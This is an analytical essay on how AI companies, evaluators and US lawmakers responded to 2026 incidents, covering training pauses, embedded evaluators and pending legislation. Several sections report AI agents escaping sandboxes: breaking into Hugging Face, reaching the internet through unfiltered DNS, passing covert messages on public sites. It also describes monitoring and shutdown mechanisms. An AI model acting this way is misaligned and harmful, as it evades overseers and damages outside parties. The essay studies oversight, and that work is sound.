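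A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said AI models would be hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

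At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The finding therefore has a named recipient, which many of the reports sent to governments lacked. But the executives who decide also face commercial pressure, and no outsider has a vote.

Another gap is that the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. Both incidents that led OpenAI to pause training in 2026 happened during research. The *Preparedness Framework* covers development, but only once a model reaches a Critical threshold.

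### OpenAI's first pause

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. On 7 August, it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release and said that the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had previously monitored only the training and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools by models above a certain capability, and after the 7 August finding it extended this requirement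 to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

OpenAI cites both an incident and a later assessment. The extra monitoring of Astra is a clear instrumental use of the assessment, because OpenAI gives the date of the finding and names the rule that followed from it. The pause is harder to attribute, since the break-in alone might have been enough to cause it. The finding did not keep Astra from the public for long. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after the finding, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentioned the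 launch. This is consistent with the framework, which allows release once the safeguards are good enough, so the quality of those safeguards matters more than the label "Critical".

### The pause of 20 September

The second incident, on 20 September, was smaller. An agent was working on an information-retrieval task in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. It tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found that the sandbox did not properly filter DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used this to contact a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

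The monitoring therefore beat its 30-minute target, but the containment failed. In August, OpenAI had said it was designing its controls so that a single breach would not give an agent unauthorised internet access. Either the new controls did not yet cover this sandbox or they did not work as designed.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company blocked the DNS route in two layers. It also decided to begin a new run with more alignment training rather than restart the run in question, even though that run already penalised the model for such escapes. Abandoning a frontier training run is expensive, so the decision is more convincing evidence of concern than a statement would be.

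OpenAI was already under outside pressure before the September escape that preceded its pause in training. By 11 September former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, some employees had resigned, and Sam Altman had told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui reported. OpenAI considered the escape less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, yet it again paused training. The company may have become less tolerant of such incidents because of the pressure, or because a second escape within three months suggested that the first fix had not worked. The public record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

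On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Of the three decisions, this is the closest to how a framework is meant to work, because an internal finding was judged against a standard and led to a delay. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so the timing may not have been purely technical.

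### A review before each stage

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, turned these responses into standing rules. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before it is released to the public.

During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually attack the containment to look for holes. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central control can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff can use it, then watches its behaviour closely. Release requires further protection against misuse by the public.

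The first review fills much of the gap in the release-based framework, since a model can now fail before any employee uses it for ordinary work. OpenAI published the rules about four months after the Hugging Face incident and three months after the first pause. It had the authority to act from the start but needed the time to rebuild its research systems, work that it said in August had already caused "great cost and delays".

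These changes do not remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI said in September that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders cannot check this condition because it depends on the company's confidence rather than on a specified test result.

### Anthropic's six weeks

By Anthropic's own account, no comparable incident prompted it to delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, the chief executive said the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026). The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. It wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights,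 the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic seems to have judged its own precautions inadequate before it decided on the delay, but the only evidence for this is Amodei's word. In the passage on the delay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he does not say who made the judgment or what standard the company failed to meet.

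Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes, 北京商报 reported. Claude models had reached real servers because a partner set up the network isolation wrongly. The two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In response, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Anthropic was also under pressure by late November, when calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington and it had been a listed company for less than two weeks. Amodei denied only that incidents caused this particular delay, so the earlier escapes may still have made executives more cautious.

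As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. This is an experiment and a small version of a law that Amodei proposes, which would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with less and less human involvement.

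### How much time the delays buy

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that Anthropic's 42-day pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the pretraining delay, if the company keeps it up as AI automates more of the research. In the group's model, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This is probably because every new model has to wait before it can help build the next one, whereas the pretraining delay happens once and other research continues during it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone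 by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they come from a group that favours a much longer slowdown.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would be a real sacrifice, using up nearly half its lead, but it would slow AI down by only a few days.

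Judging the delay only by the days it adds is also unfair, because Anthropic said it wanted the time for security and alignment. If the company makes its weights much harder to steal, the six weeks may be worthwhile even if the schedule barely changes. To check this, an outsider would need to know how good Anthropic's security was in November and when pretraining began.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining other models and would then have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that somebody would blow the whistle on such a public deception. An embedded evaluator would be a more dependable check than a whistleblower, because it could look at how the company was using its computers. Amodei had made this argument in September, when he called such evaluators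 the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

### Evaluators on the inside

Outside groups used to test a model shortly before release, often with little time and without seeing how the company had trained it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model cannot reveal. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do embedded work, but the two incidents at OpenAI support it.

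Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei says that rivals copy good practices partly because job candidates ask for them. OpenAI's pledge looks like an example, though it was weaker than Anthropic's commitment. Companies also promised to work with outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

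Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced four agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The fullest accounts of the terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions of each project.

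| Evaluator and host | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Its own conclusions; Anthropic cannot veto them but can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; six staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can seek redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
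| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, records and monitoring data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Lessons as the work proceeds; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

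Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

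This last rule is a serious restriction, because what worried employees say in private is often the most useful thing an insider can learn. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

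Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. This delay resembles the convention for disclosing software flaws. It makes good sense for a hole in a sandbox, which attackers could use, but much less for a finding that the company has been careless, because a patch can't fix that.

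### Who has to answer

Apollo or METR could find something alarming and nobody would have to respond. Transluce has the clearest arrangement for reporting its findings. It will give a complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee. The committee oversees the company's executives and can see evidence that other readers can't. But Transluce's published terms don't require the committee to reply. Congress, by contrast, required the secretary of defense to explain any rejection of the AI commission's advice.

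Goodfire's findings will go to the researchers who can use them to improve safety. This will probably lead to quick fixes, for the same reason the red-team handoffs did. The arrangement is less useful for holding anyone to account, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report gives some idea of how a company responds to criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of the report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this, because a staff survey was too small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to correct the public report, and it published its original review alongside an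 updated one so that readers could see what had changed. The criticism affected the risk report, but Anthropic had already released the model.

### Are the evaluators captured?

A captured evaluator serves the company it is supposed to check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

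In its reply, which is mostly about money, Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. These rules are sensible, but they don't deal with friendship or an evaluator's fear of losing access. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team. OpenAI says this is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company could use such a power to keep out its harshest critics.

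METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion in May is only weak evidence that METR was captured. Suppose a captured evaluator would always endorse the company's conclusion, while an independent one would do so 80% of the time because the risk really is low. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the evaluator was captured would then raise that estimate to only 56% (1 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.556). METR's published criticism is better evidence of its independence, since a captured evaluator would have been more likely to leave it out.

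METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first report from its embedded work. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its findings with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In private, Anthropic was less certain and thought the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Readers would not have guessed that number from the public statement, and an evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have drawn attention to it.

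However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable justification if fast progress is the danger. METR was free to state its main conclusions and say how much they relied on redacted material. Readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust, so the evaluator's independence matters more when a company redacts more.

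METR's report may have influenced the pretraining delay, which Anthropic disclosed 25 days later, but Amodei does not mention METR in the passage on the delay, and the company may have made the decision before the report came out. A better test of whether METR's findings affect Anthropic's decisions would be a case where METR concluded that Anthropic should not train or release a particular model, and outsiders could see what the company did next.

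Neither company has a good answer to Gyges's third charge, that evaluators' access depends on the company's goodwill. Amodei nearly concedes this, because he wants the law to require employee-like access at every frontier company. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases and training runs. Lifland supports both proposals but warns that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgments. An access law would stop a company from removing an evaluator whose findings it disliked. It would not by itself produce enough qualified evaluators, and METR's six people at Anthropic would still know many of the people they were checking.

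## Public forecasts and insiders' warnings, 2025 to 2026

Evaluators inside an AI company can publish only what the company does not redact. An outside forecaster, or an employee who quits, can warn the public and hope that journalists and voters will make politicians act. Anyone can try this, but they cannot choose who receives the warning, and no one is required to respond.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. He and four co-authors tell the story month by month and support it with separate papers on subjects such as computing power and security. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research, so that each model helps build a better one. China steals one of the models.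 Late in 2027 staff find signs that the newest model is deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps going to stay ahead of China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and people stay in control, though only a few of them hold much power.

The British government published five scenarios without estimating how likely any of them was. AI 2027 follows one path in detail, which makes it easier to remember and easier to prove wrong. But it was written for the general public and meant to predict events rather than recommend policies, so an official who was worried after reading it would not have known what to do next.

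In May 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, and Vance said he did not know, because China might keep developing it. Two months later, the White House published an AI plan called Winning the Race, which was mainly about building AI faster.

No documented decision followed from AI 2027. Vance questioned AI executives about cyberattacks in the spring of 2026, and the scenario may have made him readier to take the subject seriously, which would be conceptual use. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had recently briefed the administration on a model that was very good at hacking.

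Leicht thinks too few people turn forecasts into political strategy, and wrote a month after AI 2027 came out that such forecasts had worked mainly as publicity. They gave interested outsiders a picture of where AI was going. Leicht thought this publicity had done little good and might do harm, since a vivid forecast of a race can encourage one.

Leicht also gave reasons why AI policy advocates need forecasts more than advocates in other fields do. AI changes so fast that a proposal can go out of date before it is finished. Politicians have few settled commitments on the subject, so a shock can change their positions a lot, but only briefly. A group that takes up an issue once it is in the news looks opportunistic, so advocates have to build a reputation on the issue beforehand.

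A month was too short to judge AI 2027, and the failures Leicht cited had all happened before it. The events of 2026 are a better test because a shock came while several bills were already before Congress.

### The attacks that came first

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes how the system got out of a closed environment during a security test and reached the internet. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the attack, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)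 calls the attack a "warning shot" and reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board.

Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models got beyond a test environment. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that OpenAI's models had taken over a German wiki for two months. In early September, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages.

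In AI 2027, a safety team discovers in January 2027 that its company's model could probably hack into servers and copy itself if it escaped. The real attack was less serious, but it made such a scenario much harder to dismiss as fiction. Officials could also accept that the attack had happened without trusting anyone's forecast.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his claim that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers use milder language with the press but express fear in private.

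Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone, but he left open which law Congress should pass.

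Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

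Nobody can check a figure like 10% the way a bank can check a flaw in its own software. VandeHei and Allen call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", and some critics suspect the companies of hyping their products. Hype is a poor explanation here, because Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left and Hubinger's admission embarrassed his employer. But sincere people can be wrong, and three researchers who have worked at one company and heard the same arguments there are not independent witnesses.

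### Why Congress did not act quickly

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Their proposals had little in common. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" that lets people shut an AI system down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, wanted AI to flourish and urged prudence.

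Congressional leaders did not want a bill on AI risks. The House had only four sitting days left before the midterm elections on 3 November, which helps explain why it passed nothing in September, but leaders can find time for a bill they care about. Speaker Mike Johnson gave floor time to a narrow bill on data centres. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Johnson thought fears about AI were overstated, wanted companies to regulate themselves and worried about losing America's edge over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no proposal that was ready for a vote.

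Members who wanted to act also disagreed about what to do. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on an unpublished bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes OpenAI as the strongest supporter of the Commerce Committee's talks and reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried the result would let the industry police itself. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, already had a broad bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates.

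Senator John Kennedy tried to avoid these disputes by proposing a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably until the new Congress met in January.

Committees were another obstacle. Lieu and Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee, a special panel on AI. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, later argued for one covering both houses. Solender found wide support for the idea, but some members complained privately that it would take work away from existing committees. A select committee can also let members avoid thinking about a subject themselves, and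 one senior Democrat liked the proposal because the panel could "do that work for me".

The same Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, which is the reaction Jack Clark had warned about. The Democrat was the ranking member of a committee, its most senior member from the minority party, who normally becomes chair when the majority changes hands. The Democrats won the midterms, so this sceptic may soon control the committee's agenda.

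Dozens of members had heard the warning and many believed it, so ignorance was not the main problem. The few people who decide what reaches a vote either did not believe it or preferred to leave the matter to the companies.

### A private briefing and a public hearing

Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September, with an hour of presentations and no speakers from the big AI companies. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group; and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Cotra was probably the most useful speaker for a sceptical senator, because she had spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack and could describe what the agents did. Sanders was a less helpful host, because he had already announced that he would propose a ban on superintelligence and senators could easily see the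 briefing as part of his campaign.

On the same day, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate's leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states go further. These requests were specific enough for a senator to accept or refuse, though somebody still had to turn them into a bill.

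Kokotajlo testified on 30 September before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican who already had a bill on testing advanced AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) argues that companies are preparing to hand AI research over to AI, and gives about a 50% chance that they will succeed by the end of 2028. AI 2027 had told much the same story as fiction, but this time he could cite a real incident. He said the agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway, although they had gone through alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. A more capable system might do the same without anyone noticing.

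He also made two requests, whereas AI 2027 had made none. The first was for much more openness. METR had investigated only one of several incidents, which he compared to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. The second was to move computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power on this research, and suggested 10% as an example. No company is likely to make a cut of four-fifths alone, so Congress would probably have to pass a law.

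Hawley's panel was not an ideal place to ask for one, because it covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, while the Commerce Committee was handling the main talks on an AI bill. The testimony put the requests on the public record, but the people who heard them could do little about them on their own.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House acted faster than Congress. On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord is not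 legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The accord had set no dates, but on 3 December the task force agreed on deadlines with the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

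Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by choosing an auditor on 31 December, then learn nothing for a year. Anthropic and OpenAI also need to do little to meet the hiring deadline, because they already had outside evaluators at work by November. It may matter more for the other four companies, if the auditors they choose are independent and get enough access.

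### Three federal bills

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act dropped its three-year override, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor.

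| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | A developer needs approval before it can release a model | Models must meet government standards before a company uses or releases them |
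| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow, or the resources that go into development |
| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, and it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It comes close to granting both of Kokotajlo's requests. Evaluators inside companies would let the government see much more of what happens there, and a limit on resources could cover the computing power used for AI research. The overlap doesn't show that his testimony influenced the draft, because the sponsors could have got the idea from many people. He had told the senators that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier".

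The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most other measures would start only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would take effect in December 2028, at the end of the period in which Kokotajlo thinks companies have an even chance of automating AI research.

Anthropic had also circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was offering Congress a mild law five weeks after its head of alignment science had said the company had no plan for superintelligence. The law that Amodei proposed at the end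 of November is closer to the three bills.

None of the three bills is law. Most enacted laws on frontier AI safety are state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers those of California, New York and Illinois, which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The yearly defence bill has added some rules for the Pentagon. The Super Intelligence Force exists, but the companies' promises to it are voluntary.

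### The warning, the attacks or the election

The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Event | After the Hugging Face attack became public? | After Coxon's post? | After the midterms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First FRONTIER Act, public by 27 July | Uncertain | No | No |
| Dozens of members call for action, 9 to 11 September | Yes | Yes | No |
| White House accord, 29 September | Yes | Yes | No |
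| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, early December | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coxon's resignation did not influence the first FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described six weeks before he resigned. The attack probably had little influence either, since OpenAI had disclosed it only days earlier and a broad bill takes longer to write.

Coxon's post seems to have set off the rush of calls in September. By then the attack had been public for seven weeks and the long technical reports for two, without a comparable response. But the post probably would not have had this effect on its own. Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI with a warning, in 2024, and Congress did not react similarly. The difference in 2026 was that the public had just learned that AI agents had broken into another company without their developer noticing. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also voiced alarm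 a few days before Coxon did, so they may deserve some of the credit.

The accord's wording fits the attacks better than the warning. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, under the December timetable, the companies' controls must "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That kind of access is what happened at Hugging Face. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, but it would not slow development, and Coxon's main complaint was about the race. It seems the warning made the White House act sooner and the attacks determined much of what it asked for. The campaign groups gave both as reasons in their letter of 16 September, so even people lobbying at the time did not separate them.

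The accord came five weeks before the election, so the result cannot explain it, though Republicans may have wanted to reassure voters before the vote. The result better explains the strength of the December bills. Many Democrats had said in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won, and after winning they could write bills for a Congress they would control. But the bills also addressed dangers that the attacks had made concrete, and at least one Republican joined the Democrats.

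From January, the Democrats can schedule floor time for these bills, which Johnson would not do. The bills will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and when Trump signed the accord he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.
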